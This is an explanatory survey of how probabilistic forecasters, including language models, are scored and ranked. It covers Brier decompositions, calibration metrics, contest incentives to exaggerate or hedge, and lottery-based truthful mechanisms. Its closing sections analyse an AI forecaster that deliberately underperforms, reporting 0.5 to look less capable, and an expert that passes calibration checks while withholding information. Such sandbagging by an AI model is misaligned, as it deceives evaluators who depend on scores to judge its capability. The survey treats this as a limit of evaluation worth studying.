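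Bröcker shows that if one forecaster can imitate another using its own forecasts, possibly with the help of a random draw, its resolution is at least as high under every strictly proper rule. Suppose a better-informed forecaster splits the 50 questions that got 0.8 into 25 where 23 events happened and 25 where 12 happened. It reports these frequencies, 0.92 and 0.48, and 0.2 for the rest, which raises the resolution from 0.0625 to 0.087. This forecaster could reproduce the coarser grouping by merging its own two groups, although nobody could recover its split from the coarser reports. When neither forecaster can imitate the other, the ranking may depend on the rule, as in the earlier examples.

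### Bins and small samples

Murphy assumed that the forecaster uses only a limited set of probabilities. A language model may report 0.73 on one question, 0.735 on the next and never repeat a value. Each group then contains a single question, so the observed frequency in each group is 0 or 1. Even if the model made up its numbers, the formula would give it the highest possible resolution, equal to the uncertainty term, and count the whole Brier score as calibration error.

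The usual remedy is to put nearby reports into bins, such as all those between 0.7 and 0.8, and to treat each bin as a group. This loses some detail, so the three terms may not add up to the real Brier score. Suppose half the forecasts in a wide bin are 0.7, half are 0.9, and the events happen at exactly those rates. The real Brier score in the bin is 0.15, but the three terms add up to 0.16, which is what a forecaster that said 0.8 each time would score. Siegert explains that the terms describe the binned forecasts and not the original ones, so a complete account needs a fourth term for the difference, which is −0.01 here.

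The width of the bins also affects the measured calibration error and resolution. When Merkle and Hartman widened their bins from 0.05 to 0.1, both values fell by about 0.02 for System 2. That is more than the difference in calibration error between Systems 2 and 3, so comparisons mean little unless they use the same bins.

Narrow bins create a different problem because each holds few questions. Chance alone moves the frequency in a small group away from the true probability, and squaring turns every such deviation into a positive error. Even if a forecaster's 0.8 and 0.2 were exactly right, the measured calibration error would average 0.0032 with 50 questions in each group. The 0.005 in the example is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence, since 35 events when 40 are expected is not very unusual.

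Chance inflates resolution too. Sorting the same 100 questions at random into ten groups of ten would give an average measured resolution of 0.0225, more than a third of the real forecaster's 0.0625. Merkle and Hartman cite 2012 work by Ferro and Fricker on this bias. It can be partly corrected, but a dozen questions are still too few to divide a score reliably into its parts.

### Questions on mixed topics

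The decomposition suits a weather service that forecasts the chance of rain each day, because the event is always the same and its overall frequency is how often it rains. In a tournament with questions about elections, epidemics and bond yields, the overall frequency of "yes" depends partly on how the writers worded the questions.

The 100-question example shows how much this can matter. Take the 50 questions on which the forecaster said 0.2 and reverse their wording, so that "Will parliament confirm her?" becomes "Will parliament fail to confirm her?" A forecaster with the same beliefs now says 0.8, and 40 of these events happen instead of 10. No Brier score changes on any question. But the forecaster has now said 0.8 a hundred times, and 75 events have happened, so the terms become

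0.0025 − 0 + 0.1875 = 0.19

All the resolution has disappeared, although the forecaster knows exactly what it knew before.

One response is to word every question so that "yes" means a change from the status quo. Merkle and Hartman point out that this does not work for questions about quantities, such as which range a stock index will fall in. They propose shuffling the answer labels many times, calculating the terms each time and averaging the results. The results then no longer depend on one arbitrary choice of wording, but the overall frequency becomes artificial, tending towards 0.5 for yes/no questions.

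Even with consistent wording, high resolution may only reflect that some questions were easy. Suppose half the questions ask whether a particular head of government will still be in office next week, and half ask whether a huge earthquake will strike a particular city next week. If the answer is yes for 98% of the first kind and 2% of the second, a forecaster that always gives those two rates gets a resolution of 0.23, out of a possible 0.25, even though it gives threatened and secure governments the same probability. Calculating the terms separately for each topic would reveal this, because the forecaster's resolution within each half is zero.

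Another way to expose easy questions is to compare the forecaster with a better baseline than the overall frequency. Siegert did this with 27 years of forecasts of average summer temperature in Europe. He used the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to forecasts of a quantity and is in degrees here. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees against the long-run record. This fell to 0.043 degrees against a simple formula based on the previous summer's temperature, which already captured some of the warming trend in European summers. For AI forecasters, the baseline could be a model that has seen no news, or the historical rate for each type of question.

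### Expected calibration error and AUC

Papers on language models often report two other numbers alongside the Brier score. Expected calibration error is the average distance between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Turtel and colleagues group the forecasts into ten bins and take the absolute difference between the average forecast and the fraction of events that happened in each bin. They then average these differences, weighting each by its bin's share of the forecasts. In the 100-question example, the error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

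AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a forecaster rated a randomly chosen event that happened as more likely than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counted as half. The curve plots correct alarms against false alarms as the threshold for calling an event changes. An AUC of 1 means perfect ordering, and guessing would achieve 0.5.

The table compares four forecasters on the same 100 questions. "Reversed" means the forecaster said 0.2 where the original said 0.8, and vice versa.

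| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.8 and 0.2) | 0.005 | 0.0625 | 0.190 | 0.05 | 0.753 |
| Recalibrated (0.7 and 0.2) | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.185 | 0 | 0.753 |
| Constant (0.45) | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Reversed (0.2 and 0.8) | 0.305 | 0.0625 | 0.490 | 0.55 | 0.247 |

Expected calibration error measures roughly the same thing as Murphy's calibration error, but without squaring the gaps. It doesn't reward resolution, so a model trained on it alone might end up always forecasting the overall frequency. Errors can also cancel inside a bin. If half the forecasts in a bin are 0.62 and half are 0.68, and the events happen 68% and 62% of the time respectively, the bin contributes nothing to the total.

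AUC is closer to resolution, but it also depends on the order of the forecasts, not only on how they are grouped. The reversed forecaster has full resolution because its groups are as informative as the original's to anyone who knows to read them backwards, but its AUC is 0.247, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. AUC does not measure calibration, so a forecaster that said 0.51 and 0.50 in place of 0.8 and 0.2 would also get 0.753. It is as sensitive to wording as resolution is. After the rewording described above, every report is 0.8 and the AUC drops to 0.5.

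### Bias, information and noise

A forecaster may have poor resolution because it lacks evidence, or because it has the evidence but adds random error to its forecasts. Murphy's terms do not distinguish these two causes. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduced the bias-information-noise model, which is meant to separate them.

Their example is a fair coin tossed twice. Forecasters predict whether both tosses will be heads, which has a probability of 0.25. One forecaster, here called Carol, learns the result of the first toss and forecasts 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. Another, Dan, also learns the result of the first toss, but then hears the result of an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the second toss. He forecasts 1 if both results he heard are heads and 0 otherwise.

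| | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0833 |
| Resolution | 0.0625 | 0.0208 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Covariance of forecast and outcome (information) | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Remaining variance of forecast (noise) | 0 | 0.1250 |

Dan and Carol have the same relevant evidence, and their forecasts vary with the outcome to the same extent. Dan's forecasts also vary for a reason unrelated to the outcome, and this alone makes him worse calibrated than Carol on Murphy's terms and makes him seem to know less. Murphy's figures still correctly describe Dan's reports. Someone who saw only those reports could not fully separate the real coin from the unrelated one.

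An older decomposition, which the psychologist J. Frank Yates published in 1982, has a term for "excess" variance in the forecasts. Merkle and Hartman interpret this term as noise, but it does not isolate noise cleanly. By their formula, Carol's forecasts have an excess variance of 0.042 even though they contain no noise.

The full model replaces coins with continuous quantities. Behind each event is a hidden variable *Z*\*, normally distributed with variance 1, and the event happens if *Z*\* is above zero. The forecaster has its own reading *Z* of the evidence. The three components are

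bias = mean of *Z* − mean of *Z*\*

information = covariance of *Z* and *Z*\*

noise = variance of *Z* − covariance of *Z* and *Z*\*

Information ranges from 0, for a forecaster with no relevant information, to 1, for one that could predict every event. The forecaster converts its reading, *Z*, into the probability Φ(*Z*/√(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Analysts then estimate the bias, information and noise that best explain the observed forecasts and outcomes.

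To explain why one group of forecasters beats another, Satopää and colleagues change the components one at a time and calculate how much each change alters the expected Brier score. The results depend on the order of the changes, so they average over all six possible orders.

Distinguishing noise from ignorance is useful because the remedies differ. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) found that averaging several people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging would do much less for forecasters who all lacked the same fact. Turtel and colleagues applied the model to language models and found that different rewards led to similar scores through different mixtures of bias, information and noise.

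These benefits depend on assumptions that Murphy's decomposition does not require. The hidden variables must be normally distributed. The levels of bias, information and noise must be the same for every forecaster in a group and for every question. Given those levels, the questions must be independent of one another. Satopää and colleagues tested their method on simulated data that broke the normality and independence assumptions, and it still recovered the true values reasonably well. Because the three components come from a fitted model, they add up to the difference in Brier score that the model implies, which may differ from the observed difference. In Turtel and colleagues' results, the two differed by one to two per cent of the untrained model's score.

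The model also assumes that the forecaster is unaware of its own bias and noise, and this assumption matters more here. A forecaster that knew about its noise would correct for it by making more cautious forecasts, which would look exactly like those of a noise-free forecaster with less information. For example, a forecaster with information of 0.4 and noise of 0.4 that corrected itself would be indistinguishable from one with information of 0.2 and no noise. Satopää and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that, under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster that wants the best Brier score will remove any error it knows about. Any remaining error must therefore be unknown to it. That is reasonable for people who are trying to win a tournament, but the model cannot be used to check whether a forecaster is trying, because it would attribute deliberate distortion or withheld knowledge to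 bias, noise or lack of information.

### What the uncertainty term describes

The uncertainty term is the Brier score of a forecaster who always forecasts the base rate, and any forecaster with more resolution than calibration error scores better. The term is therefore not a limit on how well anyone could forecast, although its name suggests one. Rewording half the questions lowered it to 0.1875 without making any event more predictable.

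The uncertainty term is useful for comparing results from different sets of questions. In the 965 questions on which Turtel and colleagues tested their models, 28.5% of the answers were "yes", so a constant forecast of 0.285 would have scored 0.204. A model with a Brier score of 0.20 would barely improve on that. On a set where half the answers were "yes", a constant forecast of 0.5 would score 0.25, so a score of 0.20 would be a real improvement.

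Two sets of questions can have the same uncertainty term but differ greatly in how low a score a forecaster could achieve. If 50 of 100 fair coin tosses come up heads and 50 of 100 large whole numbers are prime, the term is 0.25 for both sets. Nobody forecasting the tosses in advance can expect to score below 0.25, but anyone with a computer can score 0 on the primes. For questions about governments or banks, the lowest achievable score lies between these extremes, but the record of forecasts and outcomes is not enough to determine where.

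## Models of contests: why ranking forecasters rewards exaggerated probabilities

In a winner-take-all contest, only the forecaster with the best total score gets the prize. Witkowski and colleagues use an example with one question and two forecasters to show how this changes the best report. One forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8 and expects its rival to report 0.9. If it reports 0.8, it gets the better Brier score only when the event does not happen, so by its own estimate it wins with probability 0.2. If it reports anything above 0.9, it gets the better score whenever the event happens, so it wins with probability 0.8. Reporting 0.91 instead of 0.8 worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.012.

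The rival can make the same calculation. If it believes 0.9, it wants to stay above the first forecaster, so each has a reason to report a higher probability than the other until both report 1. If a coin toss settles ties, each then wins half the time. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own report. A lower report would win only if the event did not happen, and the first forecaster gives that a probability of 0.2 and the rival 0.1. The organiser learns only that both forecasters think the event more likely than not.

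Adding a third entrant can leave the best forecaster with no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true probability is 0.5 and two forecasters report 0.9 and 0.1. A third forecaster that correctly reports 0.5 always loses to one of them, but it could raise its chance of winning from zero to a half by reporting 0 or 1.

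### Caring about both score and rank

Most forecasters probably care about their accuracy as well as their rank. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modeled two forecasters whose rewards mix a strictly proper score with a bonus for beating the other. They found that such a forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one it believes. The bonus can be public attention rather than a formal prize. According to *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2015), a handbook chapter on economic forecasting, the most accurate forecaster gets a disproportionate share of that attention, so coming first is worth much more than coming second.

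A simple version of the mixed reward is

reward = (1 − *w*) × (1 − Brier score) + *w* × (1 for winning, 0 for losing)

where *w* is the weight on winning. In the opening example, moving from 0.8 to just above 0.9 costs the forecaster 0.01 × (1 − *w*) in expected score and gains it 0.6 × *w*. The move pays once *w* exceeds 0.016, so less than 2% of the weight is enough. Once *w* exceeds about 0.12, both forecasters reporting 1 is again an equilibrium.

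A forecaster rarely knows what its rival will report. Suppose instead that half of all such events happen, and that the rival is honest and well calibrated, with reports spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose too that its evidence is separate from the forecaster's own. If the event happens, the rival's report falls below *p* with probability *p*². If it does not, the rival's report falls above *p* with probability (1 − *p*)². A forecaster that believes *b* and reports *p* therefore wins with probability

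*bp*² + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)²

A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 wins 52% of the time by reporting 0.8, 65% by reporting 0.9 and 80% by reporting 1. Under the mixed reward, the best report is (*b* − *w*)/(1 − 2*w*), capped at 1, for beliefs *b* of at least 0.5 and weights *w* below 0.5.

| Weight on winning | Best report, belief 0.5 | Best report, belief 0.6 | Best report, belief 0.8 | Best report, belief 0.9 |
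|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.833 | 0.944 |
| 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 |

The exaggeration grows with the weight on winning, which agrees with a summary of Lichtendahl and Winkler's work by CXO Advisory, an investment research site. A forecaster who is already confident that the event will happen also starts from a higher probability. The best report reaches 1 when the weight on winning equals the probability the forecaster gives to the event not happening.

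Lichtendahl and Winkler note that a well-calibrated forecaster will look overconfident under these incentives. With a weight of 0.1, events that it reports at 0.875 will happen 80% of the time. A reader who knows the weight can convert 0.875 back to 0.8 and so remain well calibrated. But a report of 1 could come from any belief of 0.9 or higher, so the reader can't recover the original belief. As a remedy, Lichtendahl and Winkler proposed making forecasters share the business they win, under "joint scoring rules" that are strictly proper and encourage cooperation.

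### When it pays to differ from rivals

Exaggeration helps in these examples because it moves the forecaster past a rival. If many rivals already report 1, a forecaster that joins them has to share any prize. A forecaster that believes the probability is 0.8 and faces nine rivals at 1 would win with probability 0.08 by also reporting 1, and with probability 0.2 by reporting anything lower.

In a large field the two pressures can balance. Suppose 100 forecasters all believe 0.8, and 80 of them report 1 while 20 report 0. The 80 tie for the one prize if the event happens, so each has a 0.8/80, or 1%, chance of winning it. The 20 tie for it if the event does not happen, so each has a chance of 0.2/20, also 1%. Switching sides would slightly lower a forecaster's chance, and a report between 0 and 1 could not win. These reports are therefore an equilibrium, even though none of them matches the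 forecasters' shared belief of 0.8.

When forecasters predict a quantity, a contest may reward guesses slightly different from everyone else's rather than extreme ones. Witkowski and colleagues consider three forecasters who know that a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with a prize for the closest guess. If all three say 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If only two say 0.5, the third does best by guessing just above or just below it. A guess just below 0.5 wins whenever the number is lower than that guess, which is almost half the time, while a guess of 0 wins only a quarter of the time.

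*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) reaches a similar conclusion for economic forecasters. In a winner-take-all contest, their predictions differ from each other more than their information justifies. But when forecasters want the market to think they are well informed, and the market expects them to be honest, they shade their predictions towards what everyone believed beforehand. Whether professional ambition pushes forecasts away from the consensus or towards it therefore depends on how forecasters are judged.

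### What many questions change

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that these problems fade with enough questions only in some cases. Organisers often assume that a long enough contest avoids them because luck averages out and the best forecaster wins anyway.

Ranking can reward misreporting because the reported probability affects the spread of possible scores. If an event has true probability *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the variance of its Brier score is (2*q* − 1)²*p*(1 − *p*), a formula that *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) uses to separate luck from skill. For an event with probability 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.24 for an honest report, 0.36 for a report of 0.95 and 0.12 for a report of 0.65. A forecaster that expects to lose can improve its chance of winning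 by exaggerating, which widens the spread. If it expects to win, it should instead narrow the spread by hedging, which means reporting probabilities closer to 0.5 than it believes.

Monroe and colleagues prove this for a case in which each event has probability *p* or 1 − *p*. One forecaster knows which, and the others know only that both are equally likely. Suppose there are 30 questions, the informed forecaster believes the probability is either 0.8 or 0.2 on each, and its rivals always say 0.5. If it reports its beliefs honestly, it wins when at most 10 questions resolve the way it thought less likely, which happens with probability 97.4%. If it reports 0.65 and 0.35 instead, it wins with up to 12 such outcomes, and its probability of winning rises to 99.7%.

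Adding questions does not remove the reason to hedge. Monroe and colleagues show that when the informed forecaster believes 0.9 and there are at least 32 questions, moving every report by 0.2 beats any set of reports that stays close to the forecaster's beliefs, provided its rivals also report roughly what they believe. However, the gain soon becomes tiny as questions are added. In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, an honest forecaster would win more than 99.9% of the time with 100 questions. The proof shows that the contest gives such a forecaster no reason to be honest, but the forecaster also has very little reason to hedge.

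Two evenly matched forecasters have less reason to distort their probabilities. If each is unsure what the other will report, and each has between about a 20% and 80% chance of winning, a single question changes that chance almost in proportion to the score on it. Maximizing the chance of winning is then nearly the same as maximizing the expected score. Monroe and colleagues prove that the largest possible distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows, but halving their bound takes about sixteen times as many questions. The result also requires the two to stay evenly matched. If one is slightly better on average, enough questions will put it far ahead, and hedging becomes worthwhile again.

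With more than two entrants, a good forecaster has to beat all the others, and at least one of them will probably be lucky. Monroe and colleagues expect that even skilled forecasters would then exaggerate, but they have not proved it. They suggest that organisers show less on the leaderboard, so that entrants do not know whether they are ahead. They also conjecture that the contest may still pick one of the best forecasters when the reports are badly distorted, which would be enough for an organiser who wants to hire somebody but not for one who needs the probabilities.

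### Luck in a large field

A tournament can produce a misleading winner even when every entrant is honest. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a tournament with 300 entrants who did not strategize. It had 100 questions, ten at each of the true probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The entrants' typical errors were spread evenly between 0 and 0.3. On every question, each entrant reported the true probability with their error randomly added or subtracted, and Aldous limited the reports to the range from 0 to 1.

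In head-to-head comparisons, an entrant with an error of 0.1 beat one with an error of 0.2 in 92% of simulated tournaments. But when all 300 entrants competed, the most accurate ones never won, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate.

Suppose all 100 true probabilities are 0.5. A perfect forecaster reports 0.5 each time and always scores 25 points in total, where lower is better. An entrant that reports 0.3 or 0.7 at random averages 29 points but has a little under a 2% chance of scoring below 25. With a hundred such entrants, there is an 83% chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster. Adding more perfect forecasters does not improve their odds, because they all make the same predictions and get the same score.

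When Aldous raised the range of errors to between 0.05 and 0.35, or higher, accurate entrants became more likely to win than inaccurate ones, though less reliably than one might expect. Winning is therefore weakest as evidence of skill when the best forecasters are very good.

Aldous doubts the model's assumption that each entrant's errors are independent of everyone else's. Under that assumption, a large field produces a huge variety of predictions, and some fit the outcomes by chance. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, which makes a lucky outlier less likely. The simulation shows that a contest can favour less skilled forecasters even when nobody games it, but the figure of 100th place depends on the simulation's settings.

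### Why no deterministic contest is strictly truthful

Witkowski and colleagues prove that honest reporting can't be the strictly best strategy in any contest where the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner, so a better formula for choosing the winner cannot solve the problem on its own.

In a contest on one yes/no question, with the rivals' reports held fixed, a forecaster's report can win whatever happens, win only if the event happens, win only if it does not, or never win. There are only these four possibilities, so among any five different reports, at least two win in exactly the same cases. If 0.7 and 0.8 are two such reports, a forecaster that believes the probability is 0.7 has the same chance of winning with either, so it has no reason to prefer the honest one.

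With *m* questions there are 2^*m* possible combinations of outcomes, and therefore 2^(2^*m*) different sets of combinations in which a report might win. The number of sets grows quickly, reaching 65,536 for four questions, but it remains finite, so there are still more possible reports than sets.

The theorem allows contests in which honesty ties with other reports. For example, if the prize always goes to the first name on the list, nobody's chance of winning depends on whether their report is honest or accurate. To make honesty strictly best, the organiser has to let small changes in a report produce small changes in the chance of winning, which requires a random draw.

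### From subtracting an average to a lottery

The first step towards such a draw is the scheme described earlier, which gives each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others, so honest reporting remains the best strategy. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) introduced the scheme and suggested using it for bets among several people and for surveys with a fixed budget. The differences always add up to zero, so the budget stays fixed, but some forecasters have to pay.

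Witkowski and colleagues turned these differences into chances of winning a single prize. In their Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, each of *n* forecasters wins with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score, or another strictly proper score between 0 and 1. The chances cannot be negative and always add up to 1.

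Suppose three forecasters report 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. If the event happens, their scores are 0.96, 0.99 and 0.75. The second and third scores average 0.87, so the first forecaster's chance of winning is (1 + 0.96 − 0.87)/3, or 36.3%. The last column of the table assumes that the event's true probability is 0.8.

| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance of winning if it does not | Overall chance |
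|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36.3% | 29.7% | 35.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.8% | 21.2% | 34.5% |
| 0.5 | 25.8% | 49.2% | 30.5% |

If the first forecaster believes 0.8 but reports 0.95, its overall chance of winning falls from 35.0% to 34.25%. Outscoring the rival who reported 0.9 no longer brings an extra gain, because the chance of winning the lottery doesn't jump when one forecaster overtakes another.

ELF's drawback is that it only slightly favors the best forecaster. In the table, that forecaster wins 35% of the time, compared with 33.3% in a draw that ignored the forecasts. ELF never gives anyone more than a 2/*n* chance in a field of *n* forecasters, so in a field of 100 even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time. With several questions, ELF averages these chances across them, so the same limit applies.

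Witkowski and colleagues prove that, with one question and two forecasters, no strictly truthful contest can pick the better forecaster more often than ELF does unless it sometimes favours the worse one. The proof assumes that the contest treats entrants alike and that their chances of winning change smoothly with their reports. Under the same assumptions, no strictly truthful contest can always favour the forecaster with the better expected logarithmic score, because that score has no lower limit.

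### Why dividing by the total fails

Dividing each forecaster's score by the sum of everyone's scores also gives chances that add up to 1, but it doesn't always reward honest reporting. In a counterexample from Witkowski and colleagues, one of two forecasters believes the probability is 0.5 and expects its rival to report 1.

| Report | Dividing: chance if it happens | Dividing: chance if it does not | Dividing: overall | ELF: overall |
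|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 100% | 71.4% | 62.5% |
| 0.8 | 49.0% | 100% | 74.5% | 58.0% |

If the event does not happen, the rival scores zero. Any positive score then wins the first forecaster the whole prize, so it has reason to focus on scoring higher if the event happens. Like the outcome weights described earlier, dividing makes a higher score worth more in one case than in the other, whereas subtracting the rivals' average keeps its value the same in both.

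Some earlier contest designs had a similar fault that can be harder to spot. They made honest reporting the best strategy only for forecasters who would not change their minds on seeing their rivals' reports. Witkowski and colleagues examined one such design, by Lambert and others, in which two rivals' reports set the scale of a forecaster's score. In their example, a well-informed forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and competes with three less informed ones. The rivals know something about the event, so they tend to report higher numbers when it is going to happen. The expected scale is therefore 0.6 if the event happens and 0.448 if it does not, so the well-informed forecaster does best by reporting 0.843 instead of 0.8. ELF avoids this, however much the rivals know, because it only adds and subtracts their contributions.

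### Picking the best forecaster more reliably

Organisers usually want the prize to go to the best forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues' second mechanism, I-ELF, runs a separate ELF lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Better forecasters are slightly more likely to win each lottery, so with enough questions the best one almost certainly wins the prize. The questions must be independent, and forecasters must believe that the answer to one question, or a rival's report on it, reveals nothing about the others.

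The number of questions needed can be very large. Frongillo and colleagues consider one perfect forecaster competing against many that are always completely wrong. With 100 entrants, the perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each question's lottery, and each of the others has about a 1% chance. After 100 questions, the perfect forecaster has two wins on average, but at least one of the other 99 will usually have four or more.

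They propose a different draw, adapted from a machine-learning method called multiplicative weights. The organiser adds up each forecaster's scores and makes its chance of winning proportional to

exp(*η* × total score)

where *η* is a small number that the organiser chooses. Suppose there are two forecasters, *η* is 0.01, and the better one leads by 0.05 points per question. It wins 51% of the time after 100 questions, 62% after 1,000 and 99% after 10,000.

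Under this draw, a forecaster's best report is only approximately truthful. When *η* is small, its chance of winning changes almost in proportion to its score on each question, so its best report is close to its belief. Frongillo and colleagues prove that any report more than 4*η* from the forecaster's belief is worse than some closer report, whatever the rivals do. With an *η* of 0.01, no sensible forecaster would misreport by more than 0.04. A larger *η* makes the leader more likely to win but allows more distortion.

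The table applies their formulas to a contest that should have at least a 95% chance of picking someone nearly as good as the best forecaster, meaning someone whose mean squared error in estimating the true probabilities is at most 0.1 higher than the best forecaster's. The first row assumes that everyone reports honestly, an assumption the other two mechanisms do not need.

| Way of choosing the winner | Questions that suffice, 100 entrants | Questions that suffice, 10,000 entrants |
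|---|---|---|
| Highest total score, honest reports | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| I-ELF | 440,000 | 68 million |
| Multiplicative weights | 170,000 | 260,000 |

These figures are worst-case guarantees, and a typical contest would need fewer questions, but they are still far beyond what most organisers could manage. Frongillo and colleagues mention a 2017 basketball contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, that had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes/no questions. The main advantage of multiplicative weights is that the number of questions needed grows slowly with the number of entrants, at the same rate as in a contest where everyone is honest. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, under I-ELF, the number of questions must grow faster than the number of entrants.

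Their guarantee assumes that each forecaster's belief stays fixed whatever its rivals report. Witkowski and colleagues' mechanisms also cover forecasters who think their rivals have information they lack. An organiser therefore has to choose between a contest that rewards exact honesty under broader assumptions and one that is more likely to find the best forecaster.

### When strategic forecasts average better

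Distorted reports do not always make a crowd less accurate. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013) modeled a contest that rewards the most accurate forecaster of a quantity, where everyone has both shared and private information. As Witkowski and colleagues summarize the result, a simple average of the strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones.

In an invented example, a hundred people forecast a company's sales. Each has a private estimate as well as a public one that they all share. Every estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of €1 million, so an honest forecaster gives the two estimates equal weight. When the organiser averages the honest forecasts, the private errors nearly cancel, but half of the public error remains because it is in every forecast. The average has a typical error of €0.50 million.

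Now suppose each forecaster tries to stand out by giving the public estimate a weight of only a quarter. The typical error of an individual forecast rises from €0.71 million to €0.79 million, but the error of the average forecast falls to €0.26 million because it contains less of the shared error. The contest has corrected a fault in simple averaging, which counts the public estimate a hundred times.

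Witkowski and colleagues reply that organisers have better methods than a simple average. In the example, an organiser who knows the public estimate can work out each private one from the honest forecasts. Weighting all 101 estimates equally then reduces the typical error to €0.10 million. With strategic forecasts, the organiser could do the same calculation only by knowing exactly how far each person had shifted. For probabilities, they point to methods that average the reports and then push the result away from 0.5, because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. These methods consistently beat simple averaging in practice. But if the forecasters had already exaggerated by an unknown amount, the organiser would not know how far to push the average.

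### What entrants would have to know

Most of these models assume that entrants care about winning, have some idea of what their rivals will report, and can work out the best response. A wrong guess about a rival can hurt an entrant. If the forecaster in the opening example reports 0.91 because it expects a rival to report 0.9, but the rival reports 0.95, the forecaster still has only a 0.2 chance of winning, and its expected score is worse. Studying rivals also takes time that could have gone to studying the event.

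ELF makes honest reporting the strictly best strategy, but the incentive can be small. In the example with three forecasters, exaggerating by 0.15 reduced the chance of winning by less than one percentage point. An entrant might not notice that difference, or might distrust a contest that often gives the prize to somebody else by lottery. Experiments and tournament records are needed to test whether real entrants behave as the models predict.

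## Theorems on what a record of outcomes can show about a forecaster's knowledge

Suppose an AI system answers a long series of yes/no questions. Half the events have probability 0.9 and half have probability 0.1, and the AI knows which are which. If it reports these probabilities, its Brier score averages 0.09. If it reports 0.5 every time, it scores 0.25 and is still perfectly calibrated, because half the events happen. A forecaster that did not know which events were likely would honestly report 0.5 every time and also score 0.25.

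Averaging the earlier formula for the expected Brier score over many questions, for a forecaster with reports *p* and beliefs *b* that match the frequencies, gives

expected Brier score = average of *b*(1 − *b*) + average of (*p* − *b*)²

The average of *b*(1 − *b*) is the loss the forecaster cannot avoid with the information it has. The average of (*p* − *b*)² is the loss from misreporting.

| Forecaster | Unavoidable loss | Loss from misreporting | Brier score |
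|---|---|---|---|
| Knows which events are likely, reports 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Knows which events are likely, reports 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Does not know, reports 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The grader receives only the last column. A scoring rule that uses only reports and outcomes cannot distinguish the two forecasters that score 0.25, because they gave the same report on every question. Both get a logarithmic score of −0.693, while the honest, informed forecaster averages −0.325.

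The AI worsens its score by 0.16 per question when it withholds what it knows, but this deters it only if it aims for a good score. If it aims to look less capable than it is, the grader cannot tell from the record that it gave up a better score.

### The best attainable score is unknown

The grader would have to know that a score of 0.09 was possible to notice the missing 0.16. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, discuss a test that would pass a forecaster if its average logarithmic penalty matched the entropy of the process that generates the events. Entropy is the lowest average penalty anyone could expect in the long run. In the example it is 0.325, provided that nobody could know more than the AI does. The grader would need this figure in advance to see that a penalty of 0.693 was too high. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters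 but not for testing one forecaster against an unknown process.

A poor score can also come from an informed forecaster that is trying its best. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) simulates 10,000 products whose time to failure is the sum of three random parts. It grades forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, in months, where lower is better. A forecaster that knew only the overall distribution scored 1.374, one that also knew the first part scored 0.949, and one that knew the first two parts scored 0.495. These three made the best use of what they knew, so more information meant a better score. Another forecaster knew the first two parts but expected the third to last three times as long as it did. It scored 1.001, slightly worse than the forecaster that knew only one part. A score of about 1 therefore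 does not show whether a forecaster lacks information or makes poor use of what it has.

### Withholding only some of it

An AI can pass a calibration test while hiding part of what it knows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) examines an expert that cares about what a decision-maker does. The decision-maker checks the expert's calibration and, if the expert passes, takes its forecasts at face value. The paper proves that the expert can pass with any "mean-preserving contraction" of its honest forecasts. For example, the expert can group questions with different honest probabilities and report the group's average for all of them. The proof assumes that the events come from a process with stable long-run frequencies.

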